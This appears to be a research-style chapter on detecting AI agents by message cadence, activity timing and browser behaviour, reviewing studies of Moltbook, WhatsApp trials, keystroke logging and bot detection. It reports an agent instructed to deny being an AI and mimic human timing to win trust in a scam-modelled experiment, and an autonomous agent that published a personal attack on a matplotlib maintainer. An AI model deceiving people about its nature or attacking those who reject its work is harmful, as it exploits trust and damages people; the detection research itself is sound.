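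Designers can also make an agent more restrained than most salespeople. *Peers4U* (2026) describes virtual classmates that discuss mathematics with children. If a child has not responded during a group topic, the system allows up to two follow-ups. After a response, it allows one more. If the silence continues, a virtual classmate closes the topic with a short message that contains no question. The system holds back all follow-ups while the child has an unread message. An operator can also instruct an agent to send one email and not follow up, and Binksmith's team used instructions to impose a broader ban.

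### A week of messages from a human and a machine

Gressel and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test alongside their interviews. They recruited volunteers for what they called a study of online relationships. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, without knowing that one was an LLM agent. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew, leaving 22. Both partners followed a week-long plan based on scammers' playbooks, limited to friendly conversation. The human partners had six hours of training. The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had instructions to deny being an AI.

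The researchers expected the agent to give itself away by replying immediately and failing to start conversations, so they designed it to avoid both. The software split long answers into bursts, simulated typing, and added random delays of some minutes. After a long silence, a second model judged whether the participant seemed open to more conversation or had signed off, for instance with "talk to you tomorrow". The agent sent a light check-in only if continuing seemed appropriate. It also went offline overnight, though it would answer a participant who wrote late.

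At the end of the week, participants trusted the agent more than the human (p = 0.007 for the overall score). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, while the scales for reliability and trust in online settings showed no significant difference. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent succeeded with 46% and the humans with 18%, presumably ten people and four. The two partners recommended different apps under different pretexts, and the humans were university staff with little practice at manipulation, so the size of this gap is weak evidence of how real scammers would compare.

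Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent. Its check-ins may have contributed to this, but so may its attentiveness, which several participants praised. Gressel and colleagues don't report how many check-ins either partner sent, or compare versions of the agent with and without check-ins. Testing the effect of follow-ups also requires long silences, which the daily 15-minute requirement made less likely.

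Some participants briefly suspected the agent, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them then decided it was human. When the researchers revealed that one of their two partners had been an AI and asked which, 20 of the 22 chose correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It may also be easier to choose between two candidates when told that one is an AI than to suspect an AI unprompted. An ordinary recipient isn't told that an AI is involved and has no second correspondent for comparison.

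Insiders said in the interviews that cost was the main barrier to fully automating the scams, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than model use. An operator who pays for every long conversation has a reason to drop unpromising ones, as the human scammers do.

### The experiment that is missing

No controlled study has measured when and how often humans and agents doing the same job send follow-up messages. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM system that holds long conversations with online scammers. A version of it could stop replying at random points and record what the scammers do. Researchers could then describe the pattern of follow-ups, but could not tell whether it differs between humans and agents, because they would not know which scammers were agents.

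A proper test needs senders whose nature is known. Researchers could give the same task, such as arranging a short interview, to four groups:

- people who write each message themselves
- people who use scheduled sales software
- agents with their usual settings
- agents with instructions to send one message and stop

The researchers would control all the recipients' inboxes and randomly assign each thread to permanent silence, a clear refusal after the first message, or a first reply after three weeks. Over two months or so, they would record the number of reminders, the intervals between them, how long each sender took to answer the late reply, and any message sent after the refusal. They would pay the human senders by result and give them other work, so that the senders had reasons both to persist and to stop.

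A study of follow-up cadence would need many different operators and harnesses, because a thousand threads from one agent mostly measure one operator's settings. For the same reason, designers should test a detector on harnesses they did not use to build it. Cadence would probably seem useful for telling agents from people who write by hand. It is harder to tell agents from people who use sales software, and if cadence can't do that, it detects scheduling rather than autonomy.

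## Regular intervals, sleep gaps and round-the-clock activity

The recipient of an email can time only the messages in their own thread, but forums, code-hosting sites and mail providers have timestamps for everything an account does, sometimes thousands of actions. From these they can calculate inter-event intervals, the times between an account's successive actions, and check whether the account ever goes quiet for a night. Both checks rely on the common but only roughly accurate assumptions that people act at irregular intervals and sleep, while machines run on timers and don't sleep.

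### Why people act in bursts

Suppose someone sends emails at random, with the same small chance in every minute of the day. This is a Poisson process, in which gaps much longer than the average are very rare. If the average gap is one hour, only about one gap in 1,100 lasts more than seven hours. People go silent for that long every night, and they also send bursts of email, such as three in ten minutes.

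In *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (2005), the physicist Albert-László Barabási proposed that bursts come from the way people choose what to do next. In his data from several thousand email users, the probability of a gap of length τ fell roughly as 1/τ, far more slowly than in a Poisson process. His model reproduces this pattern with a person who has a list of as few as two tasks, each with a random priority. At every step, the person usually does the highest-priority task, and a new task with a random priority replaces it. Important tasks get done at once, while unimportant ones may wait a very long time because higher-priority tasks keep arriving.

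If the person instead picks tasks at random, or in order of arrival, very long waits almost disappear. Barabási noted that such rules are common in computer-driven environments. But a harness can also sort its work by priority, as Hermes does with messages from its user, which makes long waits less useful for telling people from agents.

Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral, in *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*, reanalysed the same data, which covered 3,188 university accounts over 83 days, and rejected both the 1/τ pattern and Barabási's model. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, fitted the gaps much better. Reply times fitted a mixture of two log-normals, one centred on about an hour and the other on about two days. They also pointed out that the person in the model completes exactly one task per step. The model can therefore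 produce uneven waits for individual tasks, but the time between actions never varies, so there are no bursts of activity.

In a small experiment described in their paper, two of the researchers sent about twenty emails as fast as they could, without reading or writing anything, and needed at least three seconds between one email and the next. Yet for the user whose data Barabási had plotted, 9% of the gaps were three seconds or less. This is probably because mail programs can send several waiting messages at once, and servers can split one message with many recipients into several. An ordinary person's email records can therefore contain gaps too short for a person to produce by hand.

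Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009), in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, then offered a different mechanism. People start email sessions at random, but at a rate that depends on the time of day and the day of the week:

ρ(t) = N × p_day(t) × p_week(t)

Here N is the average number of sessions per week, and the other two terms describe how likely a session is to start at each hour and on each day. Once a session has started, the person sends a few more emails at short intervals, because it is easy to carry on. The long gaps come from nights and weekends. We would expect gaps of 16 to 32 hours from someone who writes at similar times on consecutive days, but Barabási's pattern predicts too few of them.

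The researchers could reject their model for only one of the 394 users they tested, compared with 344 for the 1/τ pattern. At the 5% threshold they used, a correct model should fail for about 20 users by chance, so theirs may be flexible enough to fit nearly any record. Still, it captures something the priority model lacks, and *Poissonian bursts in e-mail correspondence* (Anteneodo and Malmgren, 2009) found that it also reproduces the correlations in the email data. *On Universality in Human Correspondence Activity* (2009) suggests that similar models could also describe shopping trips and commuting.

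An agent can easily have the same structure, which makes detection harder. If its operator restricts the heartbeat to working hours, the agent is inactive at night. If it handles several messages whenever it wakes, its activity is also grouped into sessions.

### Measuring regularity

The most common measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, or CoV, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. It is 0 for perfectly even intervals and 1, on average over a long record, for a Poisson process. In 2008, Goh and Barabási converted it into a burstiness score:

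B = (CoV − 1) / (CoV + 1)

B ranges from −1 for perfectly even intervals, through 0 for random ones, towards 1 for extreme bursts. It gives the same information as CoV on a more convenient scale. The three accounts below are invented.

| Account | Intervals | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that posts every four hours | 4.0, 4.1, 3.8 and 4.1 hours | 4.0 hours | 0.12 hours | 0.03 | −0.94 |
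| Person | 0.1, 0.1, 9, 0.3 and 14.5 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.9 hours | 1.24 | 0.11 |
| Script that sends 100 messages one second apart, then waits four hours | 99 of 1 second, then one of 14,400 seconds | 145 seconds | 1,433 seconds | 9.9 | 0.82 |

The first two come out as expected. The script is the most mechanical of the three, and anyone who had watched it for a day could predict each message to the second. But it has by far the highest CoV, because CoV measures how much the intervals differ in length and ignores their order. Shuffling the script's intervals would destroy the pattern without changing the score.

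CoV can also miss a perfectly regular heartbeat. Suppose an agent checks a forum every 30 minutes and has a 10% chance of posting each time. The gaps between its posts are all multiples of 30 minutes, but some last half an hour and others ten hours. If p is the chance of posting at each check, the CoV of these gaps is √(1 − p), which here is 0.95, almost the same as for random posting. The CoV falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts after more than three-quarters of its checks.

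Researchers could detect such hidden patterns long before language models could run agents. In 2008, Gianvecchio and colleagues studied 14 types of bots in commercial chat rooms using entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If we sort the script's gaps into "short" and "long", 99% are short, and the entropy is only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. The entropy falls to zero if we also take the preceding gaps into account, because a long gap always follows 99 short ones. In the chat rooms, humans' gaps and message lengths were less predictable than the bots'. The entropy test caught unfamiliar bots better than a second classifier, which recognised known bots faster.

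In 2011, Zhang and Paxson tested whether Twitter accounts posted evenly across the minutes of the hour. Scheduled jobs often post at round times such as 14:30, which a person has no particular reason to choose over 14:23. They also treated a spread that was too even as a sign of automation, and concluded that 16% of active accounts were highly automated.

This test would catch the agent that posts after one check in ten. Suppose it checks on the hour and half hour, takes between one and four minutes to write each post, and has made 48 posts. If we divide the hour into twelve five-minute slots, random timing would put about four posts in each, but this agent's posts would all fall in two slots, with about 24 in each. The chi-squared statistic, which adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the slots, is 240, and random timing would produce a value above 31 only one time in a thousand.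 The test works only if the timer keeps to the clock, because a timer that drifts, like the one in Hermes, would spread the posts across the hour over several days.

### Fourteen days on Moltbook

Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* is the best-known attempt to apply the coefficient of variation (CoV) to agents. Li collected 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first fourteen days and calculated the CoV of the intervals between posts for the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. The other 46,094 accounts, or 82%, had too few posts.

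| CoV | Li's label | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li interpreted a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of an agent running on its own (15.3% of accounts) and a CoV above 1.0 as a sign of a person prompting it (54.8%). Li then traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a crab-themed religion called Crustafarianism, to the first accounts that posted about them. None of the six started with an account whose timing was clearly regular, which Li took as evidence that people were behind them.

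That last result is weaker than it sounds. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six originators, and four accounts picked at random would include no regular one about half the time, since regular accounts made up 15.3% of the total. Li also relied on a decline in these themes after the site had been offline, but much else about the site changed at the same time.

Five posts are also very few for calculating a CoV, because they give only four intervals, which can easily look even by chance. An account that posts five times at random moments has a 13% or 20% chance of a CoV below 0.5, depending on which of the two usual standard deviation formulas is used. With ten posts, the chance falls to about 3% or less. Some of Li's "autonomous" accounts with short histories could therefore be posting at random, although the long-running ones are unlikely to be.

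The regular accounts don't fit the proposed mechanism very well either. Li describes agents that wake every four hours or more, which allows at most six checks a day. But the median account in the regular group made 11.3 posts a day, about one every two hours. An agent that made several posts per check would have a high CoV, so these accounts may well have been automated, but they probably ran on a shorter cycle than the one Li describes.

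### The shutdown as a test

There were no accounts whose way of operating was known, so Li used an unplanned shutdown to test the method. After researchers exposed a security hole, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and reset every agent's login credentials. If the timing classes reflect how accounts are operated, regular and irregular accounts should have come back differently.

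*The Moltbook Illusion* gives conflicting explanations of which agents returned first. According to the abstract and discussion, agents with human involvement did, because 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. According to the results section, the share of regular accounts rose to 47.9% between February 3 and 6 because heartbeat agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before the humans did.

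Both numbers could be right if people rushed back in the first six hours and agents on timers took over in the following days, but the two explanations conflict. If the reset locked out every agent, a heartbeat agent also needed a person to log it in again. Li counts both results as support for the method, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against it. The 36.9% is also hard to reconcile with the main classification, where 54.8% of accounts were irregular.

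It is also unclear when the site was down, or for whom. Li's start and end times for the outage, 17:35 on January 31 and 13:25 on February 3, are almost 68 hours apart, and the site seems to have been active for some of that time. Li counts 101 comments by four heavy commenters on February 2, and *Form Without Function* describes a spike in activity around February 1 and 2.

A long outage would distort the CoVs too. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, with 60 normal intervals and one gap of 68 hours, its CoV would be 1.6, and Li's rule would attribute it to a human. With a gap of 44 hours, the CoV would still be 1.1. Li describes removing intervals of less than a second, but doesn't mention removing the outage. If it stayed in the data, the 54.8% includes some agents whose CoVs were high only because of the outage.

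It would also make the validation partly circular. An account that posted both before the outage and soon after it has the gap in its record, which raises its CoV. Accounts created later don't have the gap. The first six hours after the restart probably contained an unusually high share of returning accounts, so the accounts posting then would look irregular even if no human had touched them.

The share of accounts that look regular also depends on how long they are observed. In three-day windows after the restart, between 39% and 48% of accounts were regular, but over the full fourteen days only 15.3% were. Li notes that some accounts that looked regular over a short period proved irregular over a longer one.

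Li also checked whether irregular accounts wrote differently, looking for promotional phrases, remarks about having completed a task, and forced talk about being an AI, all of which might suggest a person giving orders. These markers had no significant association with timing (p = 0.20, with a strength of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1), and neither did the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. Li concluded that timing and content capture different aspects of human influence. This is possible, since a person can order an agent to advertise something every four hours, but we would see the same result if CoV had little to do with human influence. A separate analysis did find irregular accounts concentrated in promotional and spam topics, and Li cites this as independent validation, despite the null result.

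Li acknowledges the lack of known cases, and says the work went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools. The study shows that accounts on Moltbook varied greatly in regularity, but it doesn't establish how many had a person behind each post.

### Machines that are irregular

The busiest Moltbook accounts do not post and comment at regular intervals. *Form Without Function* calculated CoVs for the posts and comments of the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end of a 40-day period. For 99 of them, the CoV was above 0.7, the study's threshold for irregular timing. By Li's reasoning, a high CoV would suggest human involvement. But most of these agents had median intervals of less than four minutes, and the most active one produced 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. No person types that fast, so the study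 interpreted the irregularity as a sign of automation.

These agents resemble the script in our table, with bursts of rapid activity separated by idle periods. The two studies also differ in that Li left out comments, partly because agents can comment in reaction to others, while *Form Without Function* included them. Many of the accounts might have looked more regular if only their posts had been measured. A later section compares the two rules on the same agents.

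*Form Without Function* also reports that the pooled intervals of the 100 agents don't fit a Poisson process. This is weaker evidence, because pooling accounts with different average speeds produces more short and long gaps than a Poisson process would, even if each account's timing is perfectly random. The better evidence is that 142,573 of the 545,833 intervals (26%) were shorter than one second.

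Timing can also link accounts to one another. *The Moltbook Illusion* describes four accounts that produced 32% of the comments collected up to February 5, almost all of them on that day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would have no reason to comment in such quick succession on 877 different posts, so a single operator or script is a plausible explanation. This pattern is stronger evidence than any CoV in the study because the same specific coincidence kept recurring.

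Lewis (2026) writes in *Autoreflection*, "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." Hardly any person would post on the exact hour and half hour, day and night, for a week. But an agent can be irregular for many reasons. Another user may mention it and wake it early, or the site may limit its requests and make it retry. Its owner may close the laptop or run out of tokens, or the agent may check the forum and decide not to post.

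This seems right, although evenly spaced messages may also come from a fixed script, as they do in sales sequences. Li acknowledges that an operator on Moltbook could schedule their own prompts at regular intervals. Regular intervals do rule out a person deciding each time when to post.

Lewis also looked for gaps of under a second between substantial comments. The agent eudaemon_0 posted two comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. It made 6,224 comments in eleven calendar days, and 19% of the gaps between them were under one second. Another agent, Dominus, posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Lewis argues that such timing rules out human puppeteering.

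They rule out a person typing the comments into the site one by one, but not a person who told the agent to go through the forum and answer everyone, because the agent could then write its comments over several minutes and submit them together. The email records had the same ambiguity, since mail programs produced impossible gaps between ordinary people's messages.

### Accounts that never sleep

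The lack of a nightly gap in activity may be better evidence of an autonomous agent than regular intervals, because people can't go long without sleep, however much they vary their habits. The Yahoo data showed that people reply to email more slowly at night. The simplest test is to measure the longest silence in each 24 hours.

Looking for sleep gaps only works for busy accounts. If an account acts at random moments, once an hour on average, the chance that it stays silent for a given seven-hour period is less than 0.1%. If it acts four times a day, the chance is 31%. A silent night is therefore uninformative for an account that rarely posts, and a single post at 4 AM could come from a person with insomnia. But if an account normally acts every few minutes and has no long silence for several days, one person cannot be doing all of it by hand.

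Several people can keep a shared account active around the clock by working in shifts, as company support teams and scam operations may do, so constant activity does not prove that an account is run by an agent. Quiet nights are even weaker evidence of a human, because an operator can make an agent inactive at night, as Gressel and colleagues did in their WhatsApp experiment.

An agent can also pick up a daily rhythm from the people it deals with. If it acts mostly when someone mentions it or replies to it, it will be busiest when they are awake. This complicated the analysis of the most discussed agent activity log.

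### MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with around 130 million downloads a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him describing a surge in low-quality code written with agents. The project had responded by requiring that every contribution of new code have a human in the loop who can show that they understand the changes.

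In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, under the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a small performance improvement. Willison (2026) notes that the submission responded to an issue labelled "Good first issue", and that the account's profile had a string of crustacean emoji, a common sign of an OpenClaw agent. Shambaugh closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had written up the issue so that new programmers could learn from it, and had spent more time on this than the fix would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having anyway.

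The account replied with a link to its own blog, where a post of about 1,100 words attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice. An apology followed, but the original post stayed up. At first nobody admitted to running the agent, and people argued about whether it had written the attack unprompted or a person had told it to. Shambaugh thought both were possible, and asked for someone to analyse when the account had been active.

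A reader named Robert Lehmann sent a spreadsheet showing how to do this, and Shambaugh used the method to build a fuller record of the account's GitHub activity. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening until Friday morning. The hostile post appeared eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

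He also plotted the activity by time of day, which might have revealed when the operator slept. But much of the activity was in response to other people, and he concluded that the plot mostly reflected when GitHub users in the United States were awake. The log could therefore show that the account hadn't slept, but it held little evidence of where its operator lived or when they were at the keyboard.

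The 59-hour stretch of activity makes it very unlikely that one person did everything by hand. It also makes it unlikely that someone approved each action, unless several people took turns. This fits the definition of an autonomous agent. But the 59 hours don't show whether a person directed the attack, because an agent that works alone for that long can still receive an instruction along the way. In an interview for Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said that the attack took up only one or two hours of the stretch, and that someone might have steered the agent for part of the time but clearly not for all of it.

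The operator later came forward anonymously. According to the statement Shambaugh published, they had set up the agent as a kind of social experiment, to find and fix bugs in scientific software. They had told it to create its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions, finding projects and responding to issues. These reminders would explain the regular intervals in the log.

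The operator said they supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not told it to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it went online. After the agent reported the negative reactions, they told it to act more professionally. They kept it running for another six days.

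None of this can be verified, and the operator had an obvious interest in playing down their role. Shambaugh put the probability at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that there was no agent and a human wrote or manually prompted the post. For the last possibility, he cited Li's study as showing that humans pretending to be bots accounted for an estimated 54% of Moltbook activity, though he noted that this might just mean prompting. Li's study had a narrower finding, that 54.8% of the accounts with enough posts to analyse had irregular timing.

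The activity log is strong evidence against the 5% possibility that a human was pretending to be an AI, since that person would have had to keep up the pretence for two and a half days. It barely helps distinguish the other two possibilities, because an agent would have worked overnight both before and after the attack on Shambaugh, whether it attacked him unprompted or on request.

Shambaugh's preference for the first explanation therefore has to rest on other evidence. The agent researched him and wrote two long posts faster than a person could have by hand, but we would expect the same from an agent following an order. Its GitHub comments that the corrective guidance came only after the incident are more relevant, as is its personality file, which contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. However, the file's contents come from the operator and the agent itself.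 The messages between the two would show whether anyone asked for the attack, but the public log contains only the agent's actions on GitHub.

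## Typing, scrolling and pausing on a web page

GitHub's records show when MJ Rathbun posted, but not how the text got onto the site. When a correspondent writes through a form or a forum page, a script on the page can log every key press, scroll and mouse movement to about a thousandth of a second, so one short typed paragraph produces hundreds of timestamps. This evidence can come from a single visit, whereas the regularity tests needed many posts from the same account.

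### What a page can record

A browser reports each action to the page as an event, and a script can log the event with its time.

| Action | What the script can log | What the site can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | Each key going down and coming up | How long keys stay down, the gaps between them, how much the visitor deletes |
| Pasting | A paste event, or text that appears without key presses | Whether the text came from somewhere else |
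| Scrolling | The position of the page over time | The length and duration of each scroll, and any instant jumps |
| Using a mouse | Pointer positions, button presses and releases | The shape of the path, or the lack of one |
| Switching | The page or a text field gaining or losing focus | Whether the visitor left for another window |

The two most important typing measures are hold latency, the time from pressing a key to releasing it, and inter-key latency, the time from releasing one key to pressing the next. If someone presses H at 0 milliseconds, releases it at 95 and presses I at 215, the hold latency is 95 milliseconds and the inter-key latency is 120 milliseconds. People often press the next key before releasing the last one, which makes the inter-key latency negative.

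Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a logger that recorded 21 kinds of browser event on a test website. It recorded the pointer's position at most once every 16 milliseconds, about the time a screen takes to refresh. It normally sent its data only when the visitor left or hid the page, because extra messages during the visit would have interfered with the request timings the researchers also wanted to measure.

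A site can also compare the number of key presses with the length of the finished text. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), a guide for researchers who run online surveys, recommends this check. If a field contains 600 characters and the script logged four key presses, nobody typed the answer there. The visitor could be an agent, a person who copied the answer from a chatbot, or a person who prefers to draft in a word processor. The last two are more likely if the script also recorded that the visitor switched to another window shortly before pasting.

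These methods work only if the visitor loads the page and runs its scripts. An agent that posts through an API (an interface for programs) leaves only the times of its requests. The three traditional web crawlers that Kang and colleagues tested did not run the logger. The recipient of an email also has no record of typing, scrolling or pausing, unless the sender first wrote through a contact form.

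### The pause-think-act cycle

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, describe an agent's expected rhythm as a pause-think-act cycle. Nothing happens on the page while the model computes its next output, and then the harness carries out the actions in a burst. The gaps between actions should therefore fall into two groups, those under a second within a burst and those over a second during inference.

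Suppose a sign-up form asks for a name and an email address and has a box to tick. The model takes four seconds to process the form. The harness then fills in both fields, ticks the box and clicks the button within 300 milliseconds, and pauses for another four seconds while the model processes the confirmation page. (These times are invented.) A person would spread the same actions over perhaps 15 seconds and move the pointer for much of that time.

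Some measurements fit this picture. In a company report, Akamai, which sells bot detection, describes gaps of 2 to 3 seconds between any mouse activity in agent sessions and attributes them to the agent's "thinking". Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, compared 12 people, three agents and several scripted bots on a copy of a shopping site and recorded when each visitor's browser or program sent requests to the server. The medians were:

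| | People | Agents | Scripted bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per visit | 14 | 10.5 | 9 |
| Time from first to last request | 39.4 s | 43.6 s | 4.4 s |
| Gap between requests | 0.59 s | 3.22 s | 0.40 s |

People and agents took about equally long to shop, so the length of a visit would not separate them. The median gap between requests was more than five times as long for agents, at 3.2 seconds against 0.59 for people. People's average gap was about three seconds (39.4 seconds divided among 13 gaps), far above their median, so most of their requests must have followed each other closely, with a few long pauses in between. The same rough calculation gives an average of 4.6 seconds for agents, which is closer to their median, so their gaps were more even. This makes sense if an agent needs a new output from the model before nearly every step, while a person who has decided what to buy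 clicks through several pages without stopping.

Xu and Li consider request timing an unreliable indicator because it is easy to alter, although it was useful in their own data. Adding seven timing features to 33 others raised the classifiers' average F1 by 6 to 8 percentage points. Those classifiers identified every human visit in the test set, but the set had only 24 such visits, from four people.

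Long pauses also depend on slow inference and on how many actions the model plans at once, and both are changing. Choudhary and colleagues found that they could detect agents without the features they had designed to capture the cycle, because the software that operates the browser leaves clearer traces than the model's reasoning does.

### Seven agents and 56 students

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared 56 undergraduate students with seven agents that operate a web browser. Five were commercial products: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and the agent in its Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open source.

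The researchers built a website with three tasks. Visitors booked a flight from San Francisco to New York, put three keyboards costing less than $50 each into a shopping cart, or read a forum thread about chatbots and posted a summary as a reply. Every visitor had a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who had produced each record. They collected 1,000 sessions from each agent and 546 from the students.

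For each session, the researchers calculated 418 features of the browser and computer, such as screen size, fonts and time zone. They also calculated 50 features of the visitor's behaviour, of which 24 concerned the mouse, 16 typing and 10 scrolling. They then trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions to identify each visitor as a human or one of seven agents, and tested it on the other 20%.

| Features | F1 |
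|---|---|
| Browser and computer | 0.8223 |
| Behaviour | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0000 |

An F1 of 0.9994 corresponds to about one mistake in 1,500 test sessions. The browser features did worse mainly because they were identical for Atlas, Claude and Browser Use when these agents ran on the same Mac. The students used their own computers, so no student shared a complete set of browser features with an agent. In ordinary use, a person and an agent could easily share a complete set, since many agents run on their owner's laptop and a site would record the same screen, fonts and time zone for both.

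The study is strong evidence that agents and people use a page differently. But none of its 50 behavioural features measures the pause between actions, so it doesn't test the pause-think-act cycle.

### How the agents typed, scrolled and clicked

The agents enter text on a page in very different ways. The speeds in the last column are calculated from the two latencies, assuming five characters per word.

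| Visitor | How the text arrived | Mean hold latency | Mean inter-key latency | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Key presses | 97 ms | 120 ms | 55 |
| Manus | Key presses | 53 ms | 1.4 ms | 220 |
| Skyvern | Key presses for up to 20 characters | 11 ms | 9.5 ms | 575 |
| Browser Use | Key presses | 10 ms | 5.3 ms | 775 |
| Claude for Chrome | Filled in directly, or key presses on request | 0.9 ms | 0.6 ms | 8,000 |
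| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted with Ctrl+V | – | – | – |
| Atlas, Comet | Pasted by a software command | – | – | – |

The students' speed is close to the 52 words per minute that Dhakal and colleagues found in their much larger typing study. Even the slowest typing agent was nearly twice as fast as a very fast human typist. The students also typed far less regularly, with a standard deviation in inter-key latency of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than one millisecond for each of the four typing agents.

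These speeds come from settings in the agent's software, not from how quickly the model composes a message, because the text is already complete when the typing starts. Skyvern's source code specifies 10 milliseconds between keys, close to the 9.5 that the website recorded. If a text is longer than 20 characters, Skyvern inserts all but the last 20 at once and types only the last 20. In a 300-character forum reply, the first 280 characters would appear instantly and the rest in less than half a second.

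Browser Use should have waited 18 milliseconds between keys and held each key for 1 millisecond, but the website recorded waits of 5 milliseconds and holds of 10. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the browser, which probably stored up some events and processed them together. A page's measurements can therefore differ considerably from what the agent's software did.

In the forum task, the agents were told to type their reply rather than paste it. Of the agents that didn't already type, only Claude switched to key presses. ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut Ctrl+V even when its browser reported running on a Mac, where a person would press Cmd+V. An inconsistency like this can be more revealing than a latency because detecting it doesn't require a threshold.

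Counting deletions alone would not distinguish Manus or Skyvern from the students, because both agents pressed the delete key about as often as the students did. The agents differed in how they used it. People mostly delete a few characters to correct a mistake or rephrase. Manus deleted before it began to fill in a field, presumably to clear it, and Skyvern repeatedly typed an entry, deleted all of it and typed something equivalent.

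None of the agents scrolled smoothly. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to an element further down the page in zero milliseconds, probably because they could locate it from the page's underlying code. Claude, Comet, Atlas and ChatGPT Agent moved down in several short steps, as expected of agents that work from screenshots and have to look at each part of the page. Browser Use did both. The students generally scrolled further and for longer at a time than the agents, but ChatGPT Agent exceeded them on both, so long scrolls don't distinguish people from agents.

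Pointer movement distinguished the agents from the students most clearly. Before each click, an agent produced a single movement event at the target, then immediately pressed and released the button. The students' pointers moved continuously, with curves and corrections. Kang and colleagues did find that the pointers of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT covered more than 150 pixels on one of their pages, which they describe as actual movement between clicks. However, they tested different versions of these agents, and their measure adds up the distances between recorded positions, so a few jumps could produce the same total.

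The most important feature for the classifier that used both sets was whether the visitor had pasted anything. This feature works well when three of the seven agents paste and the students mostly type, but it would work less well among people who paste drafts from a word processor or a chatbot.

### When the task or the agent is new

The score of 0.9994 applies to sessions of the same three tasks that the classifier had already seen. Wang and colleagues also trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third:

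| Task left out of training | F1, behaviour only | F1, behaviour and browser |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Behavioural features alone did worse on an unfamiliar task than the browser features did in the main test. An agent's key presses and scrolls depend partly on the task, and writing a forum reply takes much more typing than filling a shopping cart. The F1 score covers all eight classes, so many of the errors may be confusions between two agents. The drop in performance could be smaller for a site that only needs to separate people from agents.

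The classifier assigns every visitor to one of eight classes, seven for agents and one for humans, so it would mislabel an eighth agent as one of the other seven or as a human. The human class contains only undergraduates at one university, who probably type faster and more uniformly than the general public. All the sessions took place on one test website, and none of the agents tried to avoid detection. Wang and colleagues expect the differences to shrink if developers make their agents behave more like people.

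The classifier's performance also took about three minutes to level off with behavioural features alone, and most agents had finished their task by then. Adding browser features shortened this to about one minute. A forum could therefore often judge an account only after its reply was online, unless it held the reply back until it had a verdict.

### What Akamai and Cloudflare report

Wang and colleagues also tested the same agents against an existing product, Cloudflare, which says it handles traffic for more than 20% of the web. They put their website behind Cloudflare and turned on both AI-blocking controls in its free plan. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Manus was in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself.

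This comparison favours FP-Agent because its classifier had been trained on hundreds of sessions from each of these agents on the same website. Cloudflare's free controls had no such training and mainly deal with AI crawlers that collect pages. The result shows that turning on a blocking option doesn't keep browsing agents out, but the researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid detection.

That detection changed in July 2026, when Cloudflare launched Precursor, which adds a script to a customer's pages and follows each visitor through the whole session. Elmore and Wolters write in the company's announcement, *Introducing Precursor*, that the script tracks pointer movements, keyboard activity, changes of focus and whether the page is visible. It records the rhythm of typing but not which keys the visitor presses, and Cloudflare says it does not link the data to user accounts or lasting profiles.

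Precursor also checks whether the signals fit together. For example, keyboard events should occur only when the visitor has selected a text field, and pointer activity should match the time the page was visible. Refreshing the page does not reset the record, so a bot has to behave plausibly throughout its visit. Elmore and Wolters argue that keeping this up is much harder than imitating one human mouse movement, because people's movements follow arcs set by the wrist, overshoot their targets and include a slight tremor.

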